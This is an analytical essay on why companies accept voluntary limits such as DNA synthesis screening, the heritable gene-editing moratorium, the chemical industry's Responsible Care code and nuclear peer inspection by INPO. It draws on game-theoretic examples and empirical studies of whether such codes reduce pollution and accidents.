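Outsiders can say less about how well members keep their promise. A company must demonstrate its screening when it joins, but the consortium does not require another test afterwards. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) contacted 56 suppliers and other organizations in 2023. Eighteen answered, including 14 members and the consortium itself. Only seven evaluated their own screening, and very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police. Companies willing to answer questions about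 security are probably more careful than average, so practice in the rest of the industry may well be worse. In a 2024 test, most of the suppliers that researchers approached, including members, filled disguised orders that better screening might have caught. The consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from well-known laboratories.

Most of the companies that Kane and Parker interviewed could afford screening. Three with their own databases said it cost them little. Most of the other established members noticed the cost, chiefly in staff time, but many considered it reasonable compared with the consequences of making something dangerous. The burden has grown, however, because the price of DNA keeps falling while expert review remains expensive. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a DNA company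 that screens, writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally loses a sale, which a supplier that doesn't screen may then win.

The companies have responded by asking for a law. In June 2026 the heads of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would protect the public and also remove an advantage from the signatories' competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large firms can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and they want public standards and a competitive market in screening services to keep the rules from entrenching incumbents.

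### American screening policy from 2024 to 2026

Federal guidance on screening was voluntary from 2010, even for suppliers whose customers spent federal grants. In 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that declared their compliance. The requirement was due to take effect on April 26, 2025, although officials had not produced the planned tests to check those declarations. On May 5, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The agencies missed the August deadline, and Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who were confused about which rules still applied.

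The replacement policy was released on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check customers, report flagged orders and use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also test the suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied on their own assurances. Grant holders that break the rules face much the same penalties as under the 2026 policy on high-risk research. The screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, if NIST gets the funding it needs to carry out its role.

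Privately funded buyers remain outside the policy, as they have been since 1976. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everyone. The biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to do so, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to screen them. The Senate bill on screening would cover every supplier, and the House has its own bill, but neither had become law when NTI wrote on November 12. The European Union may act first. Its proposed Biotech Act would require screening across the whole market, with penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

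### Geron's ethics board

The strictest federal condition on human embryo research, a ban on federal funding, left the work entirely to private money. Religion News Service's *Ethicists struggle with issues raised by stem cell research* (1999) dates the ban to 1995. Geron, a California biotechnology company, was paying for work at three American universities to isolate embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. Its managers expected a public argument. In 1998 Thomas Okarma, the vice president for research, set up an Ethics Advisory Board to give an outside opinion on the work's methods and goals, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*.

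The board could question the research, set conditions for doing it ethically, and publish its reasoning, but it could not stop an experiment or decide how Geron spent its money. In *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* (1999), board members Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues agreed unanimously that the research could be ethical under stated conditions, including informed consent from the couples who donated embryos and a ban on using the work for reproductive cloning. According to *Monitoring Stem Cell Research*, they listed the moral status of the embryo, the hardest issue, first among their moral considerations.

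The board's conditions went beyond what the funding ban required of a private company, so Geron did accept some moral limits. But the board had approved in principle research that Geron, its sponsor, was already funding, so nobody learned whether Geron would have given up the research on ethical advice. When Geron abandoned its stem cell programs in November 2011, it gave financial reasons. It had already begun treating people with spinal cord injuries, and an essay listed on The Hastings Center's *stem cells* page asked what would happen to them.

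### Heritable gene editing

Companies that edit genes to treat disease usually alter cells that patients don't pass on to their children. Heritable editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting child could pass the change to later generations. In 2015 Edward Lanphier, chief executive of the gene-editing company Sangamo BioSciences and chair of an industry group called the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, joined other researchers in proposing a voluntary moratorium on heritable editing. Medical Brief's *'Don’t edit the human germ line' call* reports that they worried about safety, ethics and a public backlash that could delay treatments already in trials. The moratorium therefore protected the line of business Lanphier's company was in.

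The backlash became a real possibility in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In August 2019 the Alliance published a statement of principles in which more than a dozen therapy developers, including Sangamo and Editas Medicine, declared heritable editing inappropriate in human patients at that time. The statement provided for no inspections or sanctions. Enforcement was hardly necessary, because the signatories were developing treatments for people already born and had no embryo-editing product to give up.

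In May 2025 the Alliance and two scientific societies went further and called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. One of the societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, argued in its announcement that there was too little evidence of safety, that there was no global ethical consensus, and that few patients would need heritable editing while alternatives were improving so quickly (ISCT, 2025). The last reason makes the moratorium easier to defend, since it would deprive few people of treatment. The organizations also gave up little by supporting it, because their members were developing many of those alternatives. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out.

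At least three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were soon considering embryo editing anyway, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Preventive raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The three organizations behind the moratorium reaffirmed it in November 2025, and Smith and Hunt (2026) repeated the case for it in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. But the start-ups had never agreed to the moratorium, and the organizations had no power over them.

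Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 because its founders fell out. One founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. By September its scientists were working in New York with embryos donated by couples with inherited disorders, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). They were taking stem cells from the embryos to test which of the company's editing tools could safely correct the genetic faults. NPR reported that this work was at a very early stage and that Preventive was also still active.

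Neither company has announced a pregnancy from an edited embryo, which would be illegal in the United States. Since 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the FDA from considering any trial that would begin one. Preventive has also set its own limit. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it is doing only preclinical research and will publish the results, good or bad, before considering trials in people. But the company has reportedly considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*. If it did, its own promise might restrain it more than American law.

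### Cost and newcomers

Companies in all these cases accepted limits more readily when complying cost little, but whether they could still sell a product seems to matter as much as the expense. Screening adds a modest expense to a DNA order, and containment did the same for a gene-splicing experiment, but both left the company with something to sell. A ten-year moratorium on heritable editing would take away the only product an embryo-editing start-up hopes to offer, so investors who wanted such a company would have little reason to fund one that complied.

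This may also explain why newcomers undermined one limit and supported others. All four new DNA companies that Kane and Parker interviewed had joined the consortium before they finished designing their screening, and on average they planned stricter checks than established members. Four companies that agreed to be interviewed are weak evidence about the most careless newcomers. Still, a young company that sells DNA to drug makers and universities can gain from looking responsible. The embryo-editing start-ups, by contrast, had a market without competitors because older companies had decided to stay out.

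It is hard to tell whether these companies accepted limits because they believed in them or because the limits cost them little. Therapy developers may sincerely think heritable editing is wrong, and might have said so even if it had been their main business. Much stronger evidence of belief would be a company giving up a profitable product for years while no law was expected and rivals were free to sell it, but none of these cases includes one. GeneArt and DNA2.0 came closest when they dropped their cheaper screening plan, but they gave up a saving rather than a product, and government guidance was already coming.

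## Why would a company accept a limit that its rivals may ignore?

A DNA supplier that screens its orders pays for the work and sometimes loses a sale to a supplier that doesn't. Some managers accept such costs because they think restraint is right. Others expect it to benefit their company by heading off a stricter law, protecting the industry's reputation, or satisfying courts, insurers, customers or staff. But many of these benefits go to every firm in the industry, including those that ignore the limit.

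Suppose five firms sell the same risky technology, and restraint would cost each of them $10 million. Each unrestrained firm adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and the restrictions that followed a disaster would cost every firm $300 million. A firm that restrained itself would pay $10 million to cut its own expected loss by $6 million (2 percent of $300 million), so it declines. The others make the same calculation, which leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster and an expected loss of $30 million each. If all five restrained themselves, each would pay $10 million to avoid that loss and come out $20 million ahead.

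Now suppose that any firm that stays out must pay a penalty of $5 million. Refusing then costs a firm $11 million, made up of $6 million in extra risk and the penalty, while restraint costs $10 million, so the firm joins. Any penalty above $4 million would be enough, and if every firm joins, no firm pays it.

Instead of using a penalty, the firms might agree that the deal lapses if anyone refuses. A refusal would then cost a firm its whole $20 million gain. But the threat is hard to believe, because if one firm stayed out, the other four would still gain $14 million each by carrying on, and the firm outside would gain $24 million. More firms would then be tempted to leave, until only two restrained firms remained. Those two would each gain $2 million and have reason to stay, since each knows that the other would give up if it left. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental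 Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes something similar in the American chemical industry, where enough companies kept a voluntary code going even though each could have done better as a free rider.

### A reputation shared with rivals

People who can't tell careful companies from careless ones may blame a whole industry for one company's accident. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects several examples from the stock market. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that recalled them.

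Barnett and King measured how American chemical companies' share prices moved in the five days after an accident at another company's plant, allowing for general movements in the market. Before December 1984, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. That month a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Afterwards the average loss rose to about 1.1 percent, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that its members had to adopt, and the loss then became negligible.

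Other things changed in those years too, and accidents explain only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in share prices. Barnett and King checked whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found no good evidence that they were. Managers were probably more worried about another catastrophe than about losses of this size, so Barnett and King don't claim that these losses led companies to create the code.

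They also found that the code protected non-members just as well as it protected members. Accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry than before the code, but members' shares held up no better than non-members'. A shared reputation therefore explains why an industry would want a code better than it explains why a particular firm would join. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* reports a compatible result from ten years of chemical industry data. Companies seemed to take part to keep a generally useful program going, rather than to gain benefits reserved for members.

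Large companies have the best reason to limit themselves. If one firm in the example stood to lose $600 million instead of $300 million, its own restraint would save it $12 million, and it would hold back even if its rivals did not. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, finds that environmental codes tend to appear in industries dominated by a few large, visible firms. Even so, only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had such a code in 1999. Most represented industries such as chemicals, oil and paper, whose risks the public noticed more than their benefits. Drug companies saw no need for a code, and Nash thinks this is because patients experience the benefits of medicines directly.

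The few companies that ran American nuclear plants had an even clearer common interest. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators to inspect one another's plants. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they supported it because they recognized that any one utility's actions affect all the others. INPO's founding chairman called each license holder a "hostage" of the rest. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out that cooperation was easier for 26 owners with 66 sites than it would be for the much larger and more varied oil industry.

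### Liability, insurance, buyers and staff

Some benefits of restraint go mainly to the firm that accepts it, so rivals have less chance to free ride. For example, a company accused of negligence can tell a court that it followed the practices its industry recommends. In the 33/50 program, the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to voluntarily cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Innes and Sam (2008) cite earlier studies finding that firms joined partly because they feared liability and partly to market themselves as green. This is decent evidence about why companies join, but a company that wants protection in court may care more about appearing careful than being careful.

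Insurers can charge a riskier company more before anyone is hurt. According to slides on INPO published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, a plant's safety rating affects its insurance premiums. Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists insurance rates among the ways INPO holds plants to account. Neither source gives the size of the difference, so it is hard to know how much of INPO's influence comes from premiums. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, membership is voluntary only in name. Devanney also notes that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect makes the plants insure one another, so each owner could lose money if a rival's plant has an accident.

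Buyers can penalize a company by taking their business elsewhere. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. A supplier that refused would lose the sale whatever its rivals did. Nash reports that Ford doubted the checks used in Responsible Care and wanted an independent audit.

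Chemical distributors offer better evidence of how buyers and other business partners can change a code. Manufacturers in Responsible Care had to check how distributors handled their products, and the distributors grew tired of separate inspections by every supplier. Their association made outside audits compulsory and expelled three companies in 1995, and nine more later, for refusing to be checked. The manufacturers' own association said it had never expelled anyone. Nash hypothesizes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. The expulsions show that the distributors took their rules seriously, but not that fewer chemicals leaked.

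The evidence on recruitment is much thinner. Lenox suggests that protests can raise a company's labor costs by making good employees harder to hire and keep, but gives no measurements. The effect is probably largest where a few specialists do the crucial work and can easily move to a rival. A limit could also drive away people who want to do the work it forbids. Comparing resignations and rejected job offers before and after a company adopts a limit would show which effect is larger.

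### Heading off a law

Companies often say they restrain themselves to avoid regulation. In 1995, six large Wall Street firms tried to head off legal restrictions by tightening their controls on selling derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. The chemical industry's association gave the same reason for its Responsible Care program.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this motive mathematically, using pollution as the example. Identical firms first choose how much pollution control, *V*, to adopt voluntarily. Consumers see this choice and decide whether to campaign for a law. A campaign costs each consumer a fixed amount *f* to organize and a further amount *m* for lobbying. If consumers campaign, the firms lobby against them, and the two sides' efforts determine how much extra control, *R*, the law requires. Finally,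 the firms make and sell their goods, which cost more to make with more pollution control.

If *U* stands for a consumer's well-being, which falls with both pollution and higher prices, consumers will not campaign as long as

*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*V* + *R*) − *m* − *f*.

Firms raise the voluntary control, *V*, until those who could campaign for a law would be as well off accepting it as they would be after winning the law and paying for the campaign. Firms stop there because any further control would only reduce their profits.

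Suppose residents would value a full clean-up at $10 million, and a successful campaign for a law requiring it would cost them $6 million. If the factories do nothing, residents campaign and end up $4 million better off. If the factories voluntarily do enough cleaning to be worth $4 million to residents, a law would add only $6 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The residents then have no reason to campaign, and the factories avoid paying for lobbyists and the rest of the clean-up.

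Voluntary restraint requires that a campaign for a law cost neither too much nor too little. If a campaign cost $12 million, nobody would start one, and the factories could avoid a law without cleaning up at all. If it cost $1 million, the factories would have to provide $9 million worth of clean-up to prevent it, and might prefer to risk a law. Maxwell and colleagues find that voluntary restraint is possible over a wider range of campaign costs if the firms can coordinate.

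To test their model, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett compared releases of 17 toxic chemicals across American states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40 percent, although they say no regulation required it. They measured the threat of a law by the share of each state's people who belonged to conservation groups. Because heavy pollution might lead people to join such groups, they used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of membership on pollution from the effect of pollution on membership. States with higher estimated membership had lower releases. The published version (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 2000) reports the same relationship.

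The result fits the model, but conservation groups can also organize boycotts, sue companies and embarrass them in the press. Companies had to start publishing their toxic releases in 1987, four years before the 33/50 program began. The test is therefore good evidence that outside pressure reduces pollution, but weaker evidence that fear of legislation caused the reduction.

### When avoiding a law is good for the public

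In the model, firms and residents usually both gain when firms head off a law by regulating themselves, because neither side has to pay for a political fight. Residents can still campaign for a law. If they did, the law would add less control than it would have without the voluntary effort, but total control would be higher. So if residents still prefer not to campaign, they must be better off than they would have been without any self-regulation.

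This conclusion assumes that voluntary restraint doesn't weaken the residents' threat to campaign. If legislators took a modest clean-up as proof that the problem was solved, a later campaign might achieve less, and residents could end up worse off than if they had campaigned at the start. The model also assumes that restraint is visible and binding. A company that can quietly drop its promise a year later may prevent the campaign and keep polluting. Even modest promises may reduce public support for a law if enough companies make them. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) reports that the number of companies taking part affects this support more than how much each one does.

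In the model, people who cannot take part in the campaign, such as foreign victims and children not yet born, have no protection because they cannot threaten a company with a law. Even when everyone involved gains, the resulting level of pollution control may be further from what is best for society than the level the law would have set. Maxwell and colleagues also warn against making campaigns too cheap with public subsidies, because companies might then stop trying to prevent them. That seems a poor reason to keep victims out of politics when the harm is severe and companies can easily reverse their promises.

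### Four changes to the five-firm example

Whether a voluntary agreement works depends on how much firms gain or lose by joining. Each row below changes one thing for the firm making the decision. The third column compares everyone joining with nobody joining, and the last shows the smallest penalty that would make the firm prefer to join. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Situation | What the firm's own restraint saves it | Its gain if all five join | Penalty needed |
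|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 20 | More than 4 |
| A newcomer that restrictions would cost only 50 | 1 | −5 | More than 9 |
| A firm that values a future loss of 300 at only 100 | 2 | 0 | More than 8 |
| Harm falls on outsiders and no restriction follows | 0 | −10 | More than 10 |
| Refusing improves the chance of a prize by 40 | 6 | 20 | More than 44 |

The newcomer would prefer no agreement, since it has little to lose from restrictions. The four established firms can still make an agreement without it and gain $14 million each. They could also pay the newcomer to join, since its restraint is worth $24 million to them in total and it would agree for a little over $9 million. One newcomer therefore weakens the agreement without destroying it, but a steady stream of newcomers would raise the risk again.

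Heavy discounting does more damage if every firm does it. At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, a loss of $300 million six years from now counts as about $100 million today. Five such firms would gain nothing by cooperating, so they would have no reason to set up a penalty.

If a disaster would harm only outsiders and legislators would not respond, companies have no financial reason to accept a limit, even one that would greatly benefit the public. Suppose the disaster would do $5 billion of harm, and each firm's restraint would prevent $100 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million. Society would gain $90 million from each firm's restraint, but every firm would lose money by agreeing. Without strong moral motives, only someone outside the industry is likely to impose the limit.

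A prize for being first makes it harder to deter firms from breaking ranks. Suppose that breaking ranks raises one firm's chance of winning a $200 million market from 20 percent to 40 percent. All five firms would still gain $20 million each from restraint, because their chances stay equal if they all hold back. But the higher chance of winning is worth $40 million on average to a firm that breaks ranks, so a $5 million penalty is too small to deter it.

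*To regulate or not* (2019) models AI development as a race in which companies that ignore safety move faster and are more likely to win the prize. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds the option of promising to be safe. A promise takes effect only if every party agrees. After that, a company that breaks its promise can face a penalty, but one that never promised cannot. Either the betrayed partner or an outside institution imposes the penalty, and a partner that does so slows its own progress. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarizes the result as high levels of the behavior that benefits everyone most. This is encouraging because nobody has to force companies to join. But the result comes from simulated companies that tend to copy successful strategies, and it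 depends on someone being able to detect a broken promise and willing to punish it.

Trade associations struggle to impose even small penalties. Lenox explains that a company can usually avoid a penalty by resigning from the association, and that fines or boycotts may break antitrust law. In *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, Pitofsky, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that the authorities would not accept self-regulation designed to exclude innovative rivals. He also opposed reading the law so rigidly that it blocked well-meant programs. Buyers and insurers can often act more freely, since each can decide for itself whom to deal with.

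### Why careless companies join

Companies with the worst records often gain the most from joining a voluntary code, because they face more lawsuits, protests and inspections and so benefit more from appearing responsible. Suppose membership costs $4 million, and the improved reputation is worth $3 million to a clean firm but $8 million to a dirty one. If nobody checks what members do, only the dirty firm joins. Economists call this adverse selection. If inspectors made the dirty firm spend another $10 million on actual improvements, its total cost would be $14 million, and it would join only if it expected larger benefits. Membership might then improve a firm's reputation enough to attract clean firms.

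Lenox found this pattern in Responsible Care. A few large, cleaner companies joined, but members were generally dirtier than non-members. For its first decade the program let companies monitor themselves and had no record of expelling those that fell short. Membership may even make a company less careful, because it already has the protection of a good name. Lenox reports that members cut toxic emissions no faster than non-members.

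A company's past behavior can help outsiders judge its promise. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities that promised to look for their own violations and report them. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the study found this improvement only among those with clean records. An industry that wants its code to restrain the most dangerous companies should therefore check those companies most closely, although they are the most likely to resign in response.

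### Moral appeals, information and threats

A moral appeal only has to persuade managers to accept the part of the cost that self-interest doesn't justify. In the original example, a firm is $4 million short of having a selfish reason to join, so managers who would give up that much to protect strangers will accept the limit. With the prize, they would have to give up $44 million. Lenox expects altruistic managers in most companies to lose their jobs or their market, except in private companies whose owners willingly accept lower returns. A moral appeal is therefore most likely to work on those owners, or on any company when the limit costs little.

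Information about risk helps when a company has underestimated its own losses. If a manager thinks restraint will save $6 million and learns that it will save $12 million, the decision changes. A manager who considers only profit would not act differently after learning that a disaster would also kill strangers.

A company that would otherwise free ride is more likely to accept a limit under threat of law, provided its managers believe the threat. *Motivating Management* (2005) cites research in which companies' behavior depended far more on the legal risk they perceived than on their actual chance of punishment.

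But a company that signs a code under threat may not keep it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used records from American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. This doesn't prove that threats weaken commitment, because companies that volunteer may be more committed from the start. But it suggests that a government should expect to keep inspecting companies after they sign. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King similarly finds that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often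 use outside checks.

The effect of a threat also depends on whom it targets. In the five-firm example, the prospect of restrictions that would cost every firm $300 million gives each one an incentive worth only $6 million to hold back, because its own restraint barely changes the risk. A certain penalty of $5 million for refusing gives nearly as strong an incentive, and a government can impose it on the free rider alone.

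## When do voluntary codes reduce harm, and when do they fail?

An industry can often report that its pollution or accidents have fallen a few years after it adopts a code. They might have fallen anyway, because laws tighten, companies replace old equipment and neighbors complain. To credit the code, an investigator has to show that members improved more than they would have if they hadn't joined, and nobody can observe that alternative.

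### What a sound comparison needs

Researchers usually estimate a code's effect by comparing its members with companies that didn't join. Suppose members' plants each release 100 tons of toxic waste in the year before a code begins and 70 tons five years later. If similar plants outside the code go from 50 tons to 35, both groups have cut their releases by 30 percent, and the members' improvement is no evidence that the code worked. Allowing for such trends can change the conclusion about a program. Innes and Sam cite one study that credited the 33/50 program on toxic chemicals with significant reductions and a later one that argued the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time.

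Comparing companies that join a code with those that don't gives a biased result if the two groups differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that the bias can run in either direction. Companies that find pollution hard to control may join to learn from others, which makes the code look less effective than it is. Companies that were about to clean up anyway may join because it costs them little, which makes the code look more effective than it is.

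Economists try to get around this by finding an instrument, something that makes a company more likely to join a code but does not otherwise affect the harm. If plants become cleaner when their owners join for that reason, the code probably caused the improvement. But nobody can fully prove that an instrument has no other effect on the harm.

The investigator also needs records that the industry didn't compile for its own publicity, and enough companies outside the code to compare with those that joined it. The American chemical industry has both, because federal law requires plants to report their toxic releases and most chemical companies never joined the main trade association.

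### Responsible Care and pollution

That association, now called the American Chemistry Council, put ten principles and more than 100 management practices into its Responsible Care code, covering everything from emergency plans to the way customers handled chemicals. The code set no limit on emissions. Its section on pollution called for "ongoing" reductions in waste but let each company decide how much to cut. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

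Enforcement was gentle. Chief executives signed yearly assessments of their own companies, and a member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association later put more pressure on laggards. Nash reports that in 1996 it started giving their names to a committee of its board, and that in 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of their performance and share the ranking with all of them.

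King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with the amount predicted from the plant's number of employees and line of business. If a plant's emissions fell relative to the prediction, it was becoming cleaner compared with similar plants.

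Members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year for whole companies and 0.021 for individual plants. These differences are small, and they stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. It is safer to conclude that members did not improve faster than that the code held them back.

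The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those ten years, so an association looking only at its members would have seen an impressive record. But after 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. They also acknowledge that their comparison could be misleading if members reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, because members would then have looked dirtier than they were.

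Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for self-selection by using instrumental variables. For companies with several plants, the instruments were facts about a company's other plants. Suppose federal rules force a company to install pollution controls in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, because it must make part of the promised improvement anyway, but those controls don't clean up its plant in Louisiana. If the code works, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner after the company joins. For the whole sample, they used other instruments, including whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

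The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for plant size, rose by 15.1 percent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline.

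That figure is somewhat uncertain. An earlier draft, with slightly fewer plants, found no average effect in most of its tests and increases of 7 to 9 percent in a few. The method also assumes that companies don't apply what they learn about cutting pollution at one plant to their other plants, although the code was partly meant to spread such lessons. Statistical checks can catch some but not all violations of this assumption. Still, two research teams using different methods found no reduction in pollution, which is strong evidence that the early code did not produce a large one.

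### Responsible Care and accidents

The same code may have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital, which employers had to report by law. In a simple comparison from their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, member plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, and other plants had 1.12. But members tended to be larger companies in dirtier lines of business, so they may have had more accidents to begin with.

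This time, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used as their instrument the share of a company's toxic releases that fell under strict federal rules on hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to control those pollutants anyway could join more cheaply, but equipment that cleans exhaust gases shouldn't stop workers from falling or tanks from exploding. By this method, the code prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched member plants with non-members that seemed equally likely to join, the code prevented only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

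The larger estimate is hard to believe. It implies that member plants would have had 4.3 accidents a year per 100 without the code, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The smaller estimate implies a fall of a little under 30 percent, which is more plausible, but matching can't account for unrecorded differences between plants. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

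Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give a sensible reason why a code might reduce accidents but not pollution. After an accident, the company may face lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can often make accidents less likely by paying closer attention. The code encouraged this by having chief executives sign safety reports and answer to other executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and releasing a chemical that the law doesn't restrict may cost the company nothing.

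Voluntary codes probably also work better when outsiders can see the results. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a study of Responsible Care mainly in Australia, argued that large chemical companies could not improve their image without improving their conduct, because explosions cannot be hidden. A slow leak into a river is easier to overlook. Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized American members of Responsible Care that fit this pattern. Some said the code had changed little inside their plants, but all 16 had begun checking the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and most of the changes the companies had in common involved outsiders who could see them.

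### Did outside audits improve it?

Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care, responded to Lenox's findings in a student newspaper article, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said the program had changed significantly that year, citing a modernized management system and a compulsory security program with outside verification. From 2005 the association also required members to have independent auditors certify their health, safety and environmental management systems. The auditors visit the headquarters and a sample of plants, and companies must renew their certificates every three years.

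Two studies found no sign that third-party certification helped, even though King and Lenox had blamed the code's failure on the lack of informed outsiders who could expose bad performance. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after certification and inside and outside the program, and found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant change in how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

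The emissions result is more informative than the accident result because serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a moderate improvement. Both studies test whether certification made Responsible Care work better, not whether the program itself works.

One likely reason for the disappointing results is that outside auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether it released less pollution. A company with modest goals could pass if its procedures were well documented. Auditors were also often checking for things that the law already required of everyone. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 but 75 percent by 2002.

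The industry's own figures look better. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), from the American Chemistry Council, lists improvements by members since 2017, including falls of 14 percent in greenhouse gas intensity, 39 percent in sulfur oxide intensity and 6 percent in hazardous air pollutants. It also reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. But this can't show what the code achieved, because the council gives no figures for non-members. Most of the members' figures also measure intensity, the amount released per unit of production. If members' output grew by 20 percent while greenhouse gas intensity fell by 14 percent, their total emissions would rise by about 3 percent.

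### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

Supporters of industry self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the Three Mile Island accident. Every utility with a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980. By 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees and an annual budget of $44 million, far more than a typical trade association spends on a code.

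INPO's teams visit each site roughly every two years, watch people at work and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the chief executives of all its members. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the executives must attend the meeting where they discuss the evaluations. An executive whose plant does badly must therefore face the people whose companies would suffer from an accident there. Michael Morris, who ran a utility with both nuclear and coal plants, told the outlet that he always knew what was going on at his reactors but less about some of the coal plants.

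Poor ratings can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. If all this fails, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can close the plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then ordered one of the two plants to shut down.

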